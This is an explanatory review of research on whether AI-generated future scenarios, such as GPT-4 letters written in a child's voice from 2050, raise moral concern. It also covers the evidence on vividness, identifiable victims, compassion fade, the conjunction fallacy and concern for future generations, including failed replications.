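# AI-Generated Future Scenarios and Public Moral Concern: Effects, Risks and Safeguards

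## What AI-generated future scenarios are and how they are meant to work

An AI-generated future scenario is an account, in words, pictures or dialogue, of how the future could unfold. It need not be a forecast. People make these scenarios with generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound and video on request. Researchers have begun to test whether the scenarios make people care more about those who will live with the results of today's decisions, and some charities and campaigners already use AI-generated faces and future scenarios in their appeals.

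For *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked American parents for a child's name, age, gender and location, let them pick a picture to represent the child, and had the language model GPT-4 write to them in that child's voice from 2050. In the published example, Pat, a 35-year-old in Boston, writes to "dad". Pat charges an electric car from solar panels on the apartment building and got married last year under trees from a reforestation project. A companion letter comes from a 2050 in which the public rejected a climate policy. In that letter, Pat got married indoors because of air quality alerts, and the forest where the couple had hoped to marry burned down in 2039.

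Pat is an absent stakeholder, meaning someone who is affected by a decision but cannot speak in it. Future people are absent stakeholders, as are dead victims, distant refugees and animals. Pat is also a synthetic person, meaning an AI-made face, voice or character that appears as an individual. The two categories do not always overlap. A synthetic refugee in a fundraising film stands in for real refugees, who could often speak for themselves if asked. Pat is a mixed case, because Pat exists as a ten-year-old but not as a 35-year-old.

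Vividness is how concrete, detailed and emotionally engaging a depiction is, regardless of its accuracy. Instead of a letter, some parents in the experiment read a bulleted "status report" from 2050, which included the line "Regular air quality alerts restrict outdoor activities". The indoor wedding conveys the same thing more vividly but no more accurately. Psychologists mostly use an older, broad definition by Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross, in which vivid information is emotionally interesting, provokes mental images, and feels near in the senses, in time or in space. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) quotes this definition and reviews experiments in which researchers had made messages vivid in twelve different ways, from adding a photograph to replacing statistics with testimony.

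### What generative AI adds

Novelists, charity photographers and campaign filmmakers were making absent people vivid long before AI-generated scenarios existed. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off they faced. A fixed story can reach millions of people, but it cannot show an event unfolding in each reader's own job, family or commute. Tailored material can, but it used to require a skilled person for every reader, or at least a lot of time.

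A language model writes a new letter for each reader in seconds and for very little money. Image and voice generators produce a realistic portrait or recording of a person who never lived, with no camera or actor. Unlike a novel, the material can also respond to the reader's input. People who use the As-If Machine, built by Ashkinaze and colleagues, first fill in a form about their circumstances. They then read an opening scene based on their answers and continue the story themselves, so they write part of the persuasive message. The software suggests the next few words whenever they pause.

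Some stories fit their reader much more closely than others. Pat's letters differ from the generic ones, signed "A Voice from the Future", in little more than the name, age, city, the word "dad" and the wedding.

### Concern, policy support and behaviour

People who discuss this material often speak of it "working" without saying at what. There are at least three things it might change.

Moral concern is how much weight a person gives to another's welfare. Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues (2018) measure it in *Moral expansiveness short form* by asking people to place humans, animals and parts of nature in four zones, from an inner circle for which they feel personally responsible (3 points) to a region outside morality altogether (0). Americans who took the short version gave a family member 2.98 on average, a fellow citizen 2.05, a dolphin 1.48, an old-growth forest 1.41 and a murderer 0.71.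 Chinese participants in *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* likewise put family and close friends at the centre of their moral concern and foreigners at the fringes.

Support for a policy is distinct from moral concern, because a person can care a great deal about people in 2050 and still think a carbon tax is a bad way to help them. Behaviour is distinct from both, and means what people do when acting takes money, time or effort. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, a study of 51,224 participants in 60 countries, measured three outcomes separately: climate beliefs, support for nine policies, and willingness to do a tedious number-screening task to get trees planted.

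The three are only loosely connected. Crimston and colleagues compared concern scores with hypothetical altruistic choices, such as ranking the end of slavery abroad against better hospitals at home, and found correlations between 0.19 and 0.34. A correlation of 0.3 leaves about nine tenths of the variation between people unexplained, although they call these correlations strong. In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, wider moral concern predicted altruistic attitudes and judgments, but predicted behaviour only in some cases. A rise in concern is therefore weak evidence that anyone will vote or give differently.

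### How researchers test the effects

Most of the evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to see different material. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in politics, income and everything else, so a later difference between them should come from the material. This inference is weaker if more people drop out of one group than another. The results also depend heavily on what the control group, which serves as the comparison, reads. If its members read nothing, a vivid letter may have a greater effect merely because it contains information. Ashkinaze and colleagues used two controls: an expert-written story on the same topic, and a session with the same software on an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity.

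Researchers who pre-register a study publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before they have the data. This makes it harder to measure ten things and report only the one that came out well.

Researchers compare effects across questionnaires by expressing them in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread. By convention, an effect of 0.2 SD is small and one of 0.5 SD is medium. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 SD moves an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, and an effect of 0.5 SD to about the 69th. A 95% confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well. If a study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. When the interval includes zero, the researchers have not shown an effect, and they can rule one out only if the interval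 is narrow.

A replication repeats an earlier study, usually with more people, to see whether the result holds. A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies of one question, so faults in those studies affect the average too. The most serious is publication bias, where journals publish striking results more readily than null ones, which makes the average too high.

### From detail to action

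People who expect vivid scenarios to work assume a chain of effects. Concrete detail leads the reader to form mental images, which absorb the reader in the story or make the event feel close. Either effect brings on fear, pity, guilt or hope. That emotion changes the reader's attitude, which changes what they do.

Blondé and Girandola's meta-analysis of 43 experiments tests whether the first step in this chain affects one near its end. On average, vivid messages moved attitudes by 0.31 SD more than plain ones and stated intentions by 0.39 SD more. Without the outlying studies, the figures were 0.17 and 0.22. Blondé and Girandola regard their findings as unchanged by this, but although the direction is the same, the effect is more than two fifths smaller. They also left out studies that reported a non-significant result without enough figures to calculate an effect, which pushes the average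 up. The lower figures are therefore probably the better guide. None of the experiments measured behaviour, and the gain in attitudes was larger for positive topics than for negative ones, so scenarios that depict disasters may gain less from being vivid.

**Psychological distance** is how remote an event feels from oneself, here and now. The distance can be in time, in space, between people, or in likelihood. Psychological closeness is the opposite, the sense that an event is near, concrete and personally relevant. Ashkinaze and colleagues measure closeness by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "Levels of scientific funding feel relevant to my life". A letter from one's own child in 2050 is meant to reduce distance both in time and between people.

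The usual explanation of why this should matter is construal level theory, which links distance to abstract thinking. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, illustrate it with a friend's wedding. A year ahead, people think of well-dressed guests and the celebration of love, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. The researchers tested the theory in 78 laboratories by randomly assigning 11,775 people to think about something near or something distant. Distance in time made thinking more abstract by 0.08 SD (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.16), compared with 0.92 in the original study. Distance in space had an effect of 0.04 SD, compared with 0.55 originally, and the confidence interval included zero. Likelihood had no clear effect. Social distance seemed to make thinking less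 abstract, but that effect vanished when the researchers corrected for a flaw in the answer options. In SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference abstract, another team reported that 19 of 20 published studies of the theory failed to replicate when repeated with larger samples.

This weakens the theory more than it weakens the use of closeness as a measure. People can still report that a risk feels near, and an experimenter can still check whether that feeling goes along with a change in what they support. But there is no well-supported explanation of why the two should go together.

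**Narrative transportation** is absorption in a story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, define it as a melding of attention, imagery and feeling, and measure it with questions such as whether readers could easily picture the events or whether their minds wandered. They suggest three reasons why absorbed readers change their beliefs: they argue back less, the story feels something like first-hand experience, and they grow attached to the characters. In one experiment, readers whose instructions drew their attention away from the story were less absorbed, and their beliefs moved less towards the story's. Telling readers that a story was fact or fiction generally made no difference. This raises doubt about whether disclosure labels, which tell people that AI made or altered what they are looking at, would weaken a story's influence,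 although "fiction" and "made with AI" are different messages and need separate tests.

Green and Appel's *Narrative Transportation* (2024) reviews the research since then and adds some limits. The idea applies only to connected events, so it doesn't cover a lone portrait of a synthetic child. Readers are less absorbed in a story they find corny or oversentimental. Brief stories, such as a one-page letter, tend to have small and fleeting effects.

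Each of these steps can fail independently. Detail can make people doubt a scenario instead of helping them picture it. Ashkinaze and colleagues gave people a story in which cuts to science funding meant a 14-month wait for a specialist. The figure helped some of them picture the harm, but others rejected it as unrealistic. Vivid details can also distract from the point. In an experiment that Blondé and Girandola describe, people who heard a concrete version of a recorded editorial agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract one. Making a risk feel closer does not always change attitudes much. The As-If Machine made two risks feel closer by almost the same amount, yet it shifted policy views far more on one than on the other. Stronger emotion does not always lead to support or action either. The letters from 2050 increased empathy for future people but had no detectable effect on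 policy support or donations.

People can also respond to a scenario personally without connecting it to politics. Episodic framing presents a problem through one case, while thematic framing presents its general pattern and causes. All the scenarios described so far are largely episodic. Some participants in Ashkinaze and colleagues' study focused so much on their own delayed care that they paid less attention to science funding as a public question.

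### Two starting views

Some people believe that we care too little about distant people and large groups, and that vivid descriptions correct this. The philosopher William MacAskill argues that a child cutting herself on broken glass matters just as much if it happens in a century as if it happens next week. According to Nautilus' *Yes, We Can Care About People Who Don't Exist Yet* (2024), the psychologists Matthew Coleman and David DeSteno found that people accept this in principle but still feel less for someone who will break an ankle in 25 years than for someone who breaks one now. The gap closed when participants vividly imagined the future person's suffering. People also show scope insensitivity, which means they respond about equally to a problem whether it affects few people or many. If all this is right, a dry report isn't neutral, because it leaves readers' existing bias in place,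 while a letter from Pat brings them closer to the concern that future people deserve.

Others think vividness itself is the bias. The story of Pat's ruined wedding does not show how many people will suffer or how probable the suffering is. Each added detail also makes a scenario less likely, because it is one more thing that has to come true. Ten independent details, each 90 per cent likely, will all hold only about 35 per cent of the time. Readers do not seem to allow for this. Green and Appel describe an experiment in which a story about a pupil who dropped out of school changed readers' beliefs about why pupils drop out, even when the researchers had told them that the case was not typical. Sceptics also cite the identifiable victim effect, the reported tendency to give more help to one specific person than to anonymous or statistical victims, as a case of vividness drawing help away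 from the many. A false future can also be as moving as a likely one, and Ashkinaze and colleagues concede that their own system could make "manufactured risks" feel personal. Whether such influence is manipulation, meaning influence that is wrongful because of how it works on a person, depends on which account of manipulation one accepts. Much of the disagreement with the first camp, though, is about whether vivid material makes concern follow the size and likelihood of a harm more closely or only makes it stronger, which experiments can test.

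## Experiments on single victims and statistics

The oldest experiments that bear on this disagreement compare appeals for one particular person with appeals for many anonymous people. They don't involve AI or the future, and they take their question from a 1968 article by the economist Thomas Schelling, who distinguished individual lives from statistical lives. A crash barrier saves statistical lives because nobody can say whose lives it will save. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) quotes Schelling's remark that a particular person's death invokes "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe", most of which disappears when the death is statistical. The paper's example is Jessica McClure, a child who got trapped in a well in Texas in 1987. The public sent more than $700,000, which could perhaps have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care.

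### A victim with no name or face

A child in a well differs from a statistical victim in several ways, any of which might explain why people give more to help the child. The child is more vivid, and is certain to suffer, whereas a statistical victim only might. The accident has already happened, so people can feel responsible for what comes next. The child is also the only one at risk, so a rescue saves the whole group. Jenni and Loewenstein tested these four explanations in 1997 and found strong support only for the last.

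Small and Loewenstein doubted that vividness fully explained the effect, so they designed a test in which the victim had no vivid features. They gave students $10 each in tokens, then had half of them draw a card that took the tokens away. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it, identified only by a number. Some drew that number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Those who already had a number gave $3.42 on average and the others gave $2.12, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations.

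The second experiment took place around Pittsburgh, where 234 people had just earned $5 for filling in a survey. They read a letter from the housing charity Habitat for Humanity, which described four needy families and asked for money to build a house for one of them. Some read that the charity had already chosen the family and others that it would choose later, but nobody learned which family it was. The first group gave $2.93 on average and the second gave $2.33. This difference is about 0.26 standard deviations and only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

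Together, the two results suggest that people give more to someone whose identity is already settled, even when they know nothing else about that person. If so, future people are at a disadvantage, because nobody can yet say who most of them will be. The experiments don't show that a name or a photograph increases giving further.

### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov added names and faces in 2005. Their participants read about either one sick child or a group of eight who needed a costly treatment. The sum required was the same in both cases. People gave far more to the single child and felt more distress, but only if they knew the children's names and ages and saw their photographs (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014, *Compassion Fade*). Without those details, one child and eight children got similar help (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018, *The elusive power of the individual victim*).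 The usual explanation is that we see a single person as a coherent unit, so we think harder about one person than about a group and form a stronger impression.

Västfjäll and colleagues concluded that sympathy starts to fall when there are two children rather than one. They showed Swedish students a picture and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl, or Moussa, a nine-year-old boy, or both. In the first study, students offered 37.7 kronor of imaginary money for one child and 26.3 for two. In the second, students who had just earned 70 kronor in coins could donate some of it, and they gave 24.5 kronor for one child and 21.5 for two. Students also felt less good about donating to two children than to one, which the researchers think explains the smaller gifts. The researchers call the decline **compassion fade**, and found that it reversed when they described several children as a single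 unit.

The drop was 12 per cent in the version with real money, compared with 30 per cent in the other version. The smaller drop was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction.

### What deliberation did to giving

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested whether people who knew about the effect would treat single and statistical victims alike. They paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 for an unrelated survey and handed them a request from Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, who faced hunger in Mali, and saw her picture. Others read figures, such as the more than 11 million people in Ethiopia who needed food. People gave an average of $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the figures.

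Half of the participants, however, had first read a short lesson about how people react more strongly to specific people than to statistics. In that half, Rokia received $1.36 and the statistical victims $1.26. The lesson narrowed the gap almost entirely by reducing donations to Rokia.

Small and colleagues worried that participants had taken "more" in the lesson to mean "too much". They gave another 99 people the lesson in one of two wordings, "more" to specific people or "less" to statistics, and the wording made no difference. In a third study, adding the hunger figures to Rokia's story reduced donations from $2.38 to $1.43. In the fourth, people first either solved arithmetic problems or answered questions about their feelings, such as what they felt on hearing the word "baby". Rokia received $1.19 after the arithmetic and $2.34 after the questions about feelings, while the statistical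 victims received about $1.50 either way.

Their explanation is that sympathy comes quickly and without effort, and that deliberate thought can suppress it but can't easily create it where there was little to begin with.

I would expect such an explanation to show up in people's feelings as well as their donations, and it mostly didn't.

In the first study, participants rated how upset, touched and sympathetic they were, and the ratings for Rokia and for the statistics did not differ significantly. The only hint that feelings influenced donations was that the two correlated more strongly (0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39) among those who read about Rokia without the lesson. The pattern of donations also depends on that one group of about 30 people, since the other three groups all gave between $1.17 and $1.36 on average. The fourth study had no group that skipped both questionnaires, so it doesn't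 show whether doing arithmetic reduced generosity or thinking about babies increased it.

Hart and colleagues add that the two appeals differed in many ways, any of which could have produced the gap. Rokia's appeal told a child's story, with a photograph and an account of how the money would help her. The other had no picture, listed facts about whole populations, including adults, and left out what a donation would do.

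The finding about deliberation has some later support. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll, 2024) cites a 2022 experiment in which prompting people to deliberate also lowered giving to a single victim without raising it for many victims. But deliberation does not always make people less generous. Small and colleagues point to a study of aid for people with AIDS, in which distracted participants gave less help to patients they blamed for their infection than to those they did not blame. Without distraction, liberals helped both groups equally, but conservatives did not.

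### Larger tests

None of the experiments described so far had more than 234 participants. Small samples produce erratic estimates, and publication bias then favours the high ones.

*The identifiable victim effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) averaged 41 effects and found a correlation of 0.05, or about 0.1 SD, which is half the size of a small effect. The largest studies found almost no effect. One with 12,802 participants had a correlation of 0.004.

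Maier, Wong and Feldman reanalysed these studies with a method that allows for publication bias and estimated an effect of 0.002. They calculated that the data were about 15 times as probable if the effect did not exist as if it did. But *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that a result near zero doesn't prove that the true effect is near zero, because the method averages in a model where the effect is exactly zero, which pulls the estimate down.

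The new experiments don't depend on that method. Maier, Wong and Feldman also repeated the work on Rokia, and the replication atlas containing FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* lists their attempt as failed. The type of victim explained essentially none of the variation in donations, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.3 per cent.

Majumder and colleagues repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 Americans and kept 1,835 of them in the analysis. Participants offered about the same whether they read about one child or eight, and whether or not they learned the children's names and saw their faces. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* records this as a failed replication too. Participants offered about 0.2 SD less to children described as Russian than to those described as American.

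Hart and colleagues tried to remove the differences between the appeals. In their second study, 1,085 Americans read the same story about either Rokia or "girls across the East African country of Kenya", with a photograph of a child, a map or no picture. Neither the number of victims nor the picture affected feelings, donations, volunteering or support for government aid. The study was large enough to detect a correlation of about 0.11, but it could easily have missed one of 0.05.

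Moche and colleagues tried hardest to produce the effect. They asked people to imagine an appeal for Christmas presents for 20 poor children at a kindergarten. Adding a photograph of one child made no reliable difference to how much people offered. Adding a few lines about Laura, aged four, whose parents could not afford presents, increased distress but not offers. The researchers then had people build a detailed mental picture of a child who gets no present on Christmas Day. Among people who saw only the photograph and then did this exercise, distress was 4.89 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.88 among people who had neither photograph nor exercise. Offers still didn't change.

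In the next study, some participants read a letter from the parents of a girl who had died of cancer, and others read a plain description of a hospital's work. The letter caused more distress but raised less money, $55.51 compared with $70.70. This may be because the girl could no longer be helped and the money would go to 20 other children.

In these experiments, detail produced images and emotion, but the emotion did not reliably lead people to give. Feelings are still relevant, because in the Christmas study people who rated their feelings before naming a sum offered $59.53, while those who named the sum first offered $46.18. Drawing people's attention to a feeling may affect giving more than making the feeling stronger.

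The most recent review, *The Science of Philanthropy Cleanup* by René Bekkers and colleagues (2026), reached a similar conclusion. According to a summary by Lake (2026), *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, fewer than 1 per cent of the publications on giving that it screened were replications, and about 60 per cent of those reached the same conclusion as the original. The identifiable victim effect was among the findings that did not hold up, both in field experiments and in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. The evidence for asking people directly for money and for matching their donations did hold up.

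### What could survive

The failed replications also have weaknesses. Majumder's participants only imagined that they had $5 to give, Moche's imagined the whole appeal, and Hart's pledged part of a $50 prize that they would probably not win. People who don't expect to pay may offer a respectable sum whatever they read. Majumder's $5 limit may also have masked differences between groups, since more than a third of one group offered the full amount.

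This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't explain much. Kogut and Ritov found their effect with both hypothetical and real money, and in the Swedish experiments the gap was larger when the money was hypothetical. The effect also didn't appear in the field experiments in Bekkers's review.

A better defence is that the effect is real but narrow. Lee and Feeley found it reliable mainly in studies with features such as a photographed child in poverty, a victim who bore little responsibility for the need, and a request for money. That description fits Rokia but not Majumder's sick children. But Hart's second study, which used Rokia's story and photographs of poor children, found no effect. Sorting 41 results by enough features will also produce some group in which the effect looks stronger. A large, pre-registered experiment with a poor child's photograph and real donations would be a much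 better test than further sorting.

Even an effect of 0.05 might be useful to fundraisers, since a charity that sends a million letters could profit from it. It is also not far below the average for fundraising techniques. *What works to increase charitable donations?* (2022), which combines 21 systematic reviews, puts that average at 0.08, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.12, and still recommends emphasising individual beneficiaries. But the faults of those reviews also weaken the recommendation, and Bekkers and colleagues warn that averages of published studies probably overstate effects.

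Hart and colleagues cite research in which featuring one victim drew more help when the help would go to that victim rather than to a wider group. A synthetic person cannot receive help, so an honest appeal built around one would lose this advantage.

### Insensitivity to numbers

If people really do offer the same amount for one child as for eight, there is no identifiable victim effect, but their behaviour is still odd. In Majumder's scenario, $500,000 would save either the one child or all eight, so each dollar for the group did eight times as much good, yet people offered no more. This is scope insensitivity. It differs from compassion fade, in which help falls as the number of victims rises. The failed replications count against compassion fade much more than against scope insensitivity.

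Other experiments have also found that giving does not rise in proportion to the number of victims. Västfjäll and colleagues mention one in which people who saw photographs gave about as much to save one panda as to save four. When Moche and colleagues varied the size of the kindergarten, people offered $38.94 for 20 children and $74.98 for 200, a difference that was not statistically significant and was far short of tenfold. A common explanation is that feelings respond to images but hardly to quantity. A brain-imaging study described in UK Fundraising's *Brain study reveals what limits our compassion for large-scale and overseas crises* is consistent with this explanation. British participants read 200 headlines about real events in the scanner, and their neural responses were surprisingly muted when many lives were at risk or when the victims were abroad. These neural responses do not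 establish how much people would donate.

Giving the same amount can be sensible, however, because $5 buys the same quantity of food whether three million or eleven million people are hungry. The case for calling it a bias is much stronger when the same money would help more people, as with the eight sick children.

People respond more to numbers with **unit asking**, in which the fundraiser first asks how much they would give to help one child, and then how much for the whole group. Moche's participants then offered $62.92 for 20 children and $203.67 for 200. The second amount is only about three times the first, but the difference was now statistically significant, and Bekkers and colleagues include unit asking among the techniques that replicate. It worked both with and without a child's photograph. Unit asking seems to help because it makes people compare one with many, a comparison that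 a portrait or a letter from a single person does not prompt.

### One person's story and support for a policy

Episodic framing, which presents an issue through a single case, might affect donations and policy support differently, because a donation can go to one person but a policy has to deal with a pattern. Hart and colleagues describe experiments by Iyengar in which Americans read about poverty through either one poor person or national statistics (thematic framing). Those who read the statistics were more supportive of welfare. Hart had also found that people who read about the danger of climate change to many polar bears supported climate policy more than people who read about one bear, though the two groups were equally willing to change their own habits.

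The proposed reason is that a story about one person leads readers to ask what that person did wrong. A reader can feel sorry for a single mother who has lost her job and still think she should have chosen a different one. A reader who doesn't blame her may still conclude only that she needs a donation, not that the law should change. Unemployment figures make it harder to blame the unemployed, because millions of people are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. But the bears can hardly be blamed, so responsibility can't be the only explanation.

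In their first study, Hart and colleagues measured both donations and policy support among 924 Americans. Participants read about Ruth, a single mother in poverty, or about five such women, millions of them, or Ruth together with the millions. If the theory was right, reading about Ruth alone should have raised donations and lowered support for government help, but it did neither. The women's location mattered far more, with support for the policies roughly 0.9 SD higher when the mothers lived in the United States than in Kenya. Some of that gap probably reflects a view about where the American government should spend money, not how much the mothers matter.

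So there is no good basis for assuming that a single story will reliably reduce or increase support for a policy. It is safer to expect that sympathy and policy support can change separately, as they did with the letters from 2050.

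## Experiments on imagining future events and future people

The victims in those appeals already existed, or participants were meant to think so. Psychologists have also asked people to picture things that haven't happened yet, and have tested whether imagining an event changes how probable it seems and how much people care about those it would affect. The two effects need separate treatment, because a scenario that makes people care more about 2050 may also give them a less accurate idea of what 2050 will be like.

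### Imagined events seem more probable

Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. People tended to think the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win. Carroll explained this by the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

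Explaining an outcome has a similar effect. In a 1977 study, Lee Ross and colleagues gave people a clinical patient's case history and asked them to explain why the patient later did something, such as running for political office. Explaining the event made it seem more likely, even to people who knew from the start that it was hypothetical.

How easily people can imagine an event also affects how likely they think it is. In an experiment published in 1985 by Steven Sherman and colleagues, students read about an invented disease that was said to be spreading on campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others read about obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who only read about them. Trying to imagine the obscure symptoms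 made the disease seem less likely. Ready-made scenarios might avoid this problem because readers don't have to come up with the details themselves, but in the trial of letters from 2050, the good future came to seem less likely.

One early experiment measured behaviour. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter reported in 1982 that about 47 per cent of Arizona householders who had imagined themselves enjoying cable television later subscribed, compared with about 20 per cent of those who had only heard about its advantages. But the householders were imagining a benefit to themselves that they could buy, while someone who imagines a stranger's life in 2050 has nothing comparable to buy.

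These experiments were small and predate pre-registration, so their exact figures deserve the same caution as those from the early work on single victims. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that people who had to explain a second possible outcome were less swayed by the first. Presenting two contrasting futures should therefore distort people's expectations less than presenting only one.

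### Why a longer story can seem more likely

Each added detail makes a story less likely, but Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone, an error they called the **conjunction fallacy**. In their best-known example, students read about Linda, a fictional former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination. When asked which was more probable, 85 per cent chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller", even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

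Their experiment with professional forecasters is closer to future scenarios. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The typical estimate was 0.14 per cent for the break alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the break together. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the combined story more believable even though it was less likely than the break alone.

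Some critics thought that the error came mostly from the wording, since "probable" can also mean "plausible" and "and" can be ambiguous. Tversky and Kahneman's own results gave them some support. When people estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent gave the second group the higher figure. Only 25 per cent did so when asked for the number of men out of 100 instead of a percentage.

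Later work has partly replicated the error. Subramanya Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated a well-known test of these objections with 1,032 people. They found the fallacy again for Linda but not for a second character, James, and saw no sign that ambiguous wording explained the Linda result.

Suppose that a campaign tells a story in five steps. Voters reject a climate law, emissions keep rising, a long drought sets in, a forest burns, and the smoke drives a wedding indoors. Say that the first step has a 70 per cent chance, and that each later step has a 70 per cent chance if the ones before it have happened. After two steps the chance is 49 per cent, and after three it is 34 per cent. The chance of all five is

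0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17,

or about 17 per cent. Yet each step supplies a cause for the next, so the full story can feel more believable than its opening.

That 17 per cent is the chance of events happening exactly as told. The chance of a serious forest fire is higher, because one could start in many other ways, and the chance that climate change will do harm is higher still. Readers who dismiss the general risk because one story about it is far-fetched are also making a mistake. To avoid misleading readers, a scenario therefore needs two figures, one for the story and one for the kind of harm it illustrates. The heart attack result suggests that readers would handle these figures better if they took the form "in about 17 of 100 such futures".

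### How far ahead people's concern reaches

*Moral Future-Thinking* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 1,652 participants, which found that people felt less obligation and concern towards targets in the distant future than towards those nearer in time, and were less inclined to help them. This bias towards the present was stronger for people socially close to the participant than for socially distant people, and stronger for humans than for animals and nature. Participants who pictured the future more vividly also cared more about it, but this is only a correlation, and people who care about the future may think about it more.

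In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) asked 603 Americans how many generations ahead should count, with a generation defined as 25 years. Most participants averaged about nine generations, while the roughly one-fifth whose concern was high and did not decline with distance in time averaged about 19. When asked about governments, the two groups averaged about eight and 14. These figures probably overstate people's concern, because the question began with a statement that protecting the world for future generations is a value most people share. The answers also varied so widely that a few very large numbers must have pulled the averages up.

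Participants in a later study rated their moral concern for each of the next 50 generations on the 0-to-3 scale developed by Crimston and colleagues. For most people, the average fell below 1, the score for the fringes of concern, at the eighth generation. The researchers connect this to the Haudenosaunee principle of considering the seventh generation. But the average for the eighth was 0.92, just below 1, so people still had some concern for that generation.

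*Future Generations Hold the Lowest Moral Standing*, a preprint that covers 15 studies, reports that participants showed less concern for future generations, even near ones, than for present-day groups that people already care little about. This was true even of participants who usually care a great deal about the future.

Coleman and DeSteno (2024), in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, studied feelings rather than rankings. Participants felt less distress about a future victim than a present one, by 0.23 SD for a broken ankle and 0.28 SD for trouble breathing. When the breathing trouble was set 200 years ahead, the gap in empathy was 0.34 SD. Participants did not predict significantly less pain for the future victim, so their weaker reaction seems to come mostly from caring less.

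The gap in donations was much smaller. Coleman and DeSteno offered 2,448 people a chance to give part of a possible $20 to a real charity that fights air pollution. Those who read that the charity helped people today gave $10.50 on average, and those who read that it helped people in 200 years gave $9.89, a difference of 0.09 SD. Coleman and DeSteno attribute this difference to the drop in empathy, but participants rated their feelings after deciding what to give, so some may have reported feelings that fitted their decision.

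In their second study, people who read about a future sufferer felt less distress than people who read about a present one, but afterwards agreed more strongly that future lives matter as much as present lives (by 0.32 SD). They were also more willing to treat 300 people in 50 years instead of three people now, although participants on average still leaned towards the three. Thinking about a future person may change people's principles even when it distresses them relatively little.

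### Exercises that widen concern

Coleman and DeSteno then tried to close this empathy gap by asking some participants to spend 30 seconds imagining a woman called Mary struggling to breathe 200 years from now, including her expression and the sounds she made. These participants reported about as much empathy as people who had read about Mary in the present. But the researchers didn't ask anyone to imagine the present-day Mary in the same detail. The exercise may therefore raise empathy for anyone, in which case people would still feel more for someone suffering now when both cases are presented vividly.

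Asking people to imagine someone's feelings may do little to raise their concern for that person. McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, combined 177 results from experiments in which people read instructions before learning about someone in distress. Compared with no instructions, instructions to imagine the person's feelings raised empathic concern by 0.08 SD (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.17), while instructions to stay objective lowered it by 0.45 SD. Many older experiments compared only these two kinds of instructions and found a large gap, which seems to come mostly from people holding back their sympathy when told to stay objective.

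This doesn't flatly contradict the result about Mary, because McAuliffe and colleagues included only victims presented as real. Most people may already feel about as much as they can for a real person, so an instruction adds little. They start out feeling less for someone 200 years away. If that is right, vivid material should help absent stakeholders more than visible ones, but an experiment would have to compare the two directly to show it.

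Other exercises combine imagining with an argument. In *Cultivating multigenerational moral expansion*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) tested two of them in studies with 8,775 participants in total. In one, people imagined dropping a glass bottle on a forest path and hearing a child approach. They then read MacAskill's argument that it makes no difference when the child is hurt, and wrote about what they could do for future people. In the other, they imagined leading a government committee for future generations and wrote a speech. Both exercises raised moral concern for people living 100 to 100,000 years from now by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

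The control group, however, read nothing. The exercises also told participants that future people matter before the researchers asked how much future people matter, so some of the gain may be politeness. In addition, only 439 people remained in the speech group, compared with 578 in the control group. If those who dropped out cared less about the future to begin with, the group's average would have risen without anyone changing their mind.

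A second study gave people 100 points of concern to divide among four groups: family, friends and acquaintances; strangers and people in need; future generations; and nature. Without an exercise, people gave about 66 points to family, friends and acquaintances, compared with 61 after the committee exercise and 63 after the broken-glass exercise. Future generations received about nine points without an exercise and about 11 after either one, while strangers and people in need stayed at about 11. The extra concern for future generations therefore came mainly from the share given to family, friends and acquaintances, not from the share given to strangers. The broken-glass exercise also raised concern for future generations in a further study in Argentina, Australia, the Philippines, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

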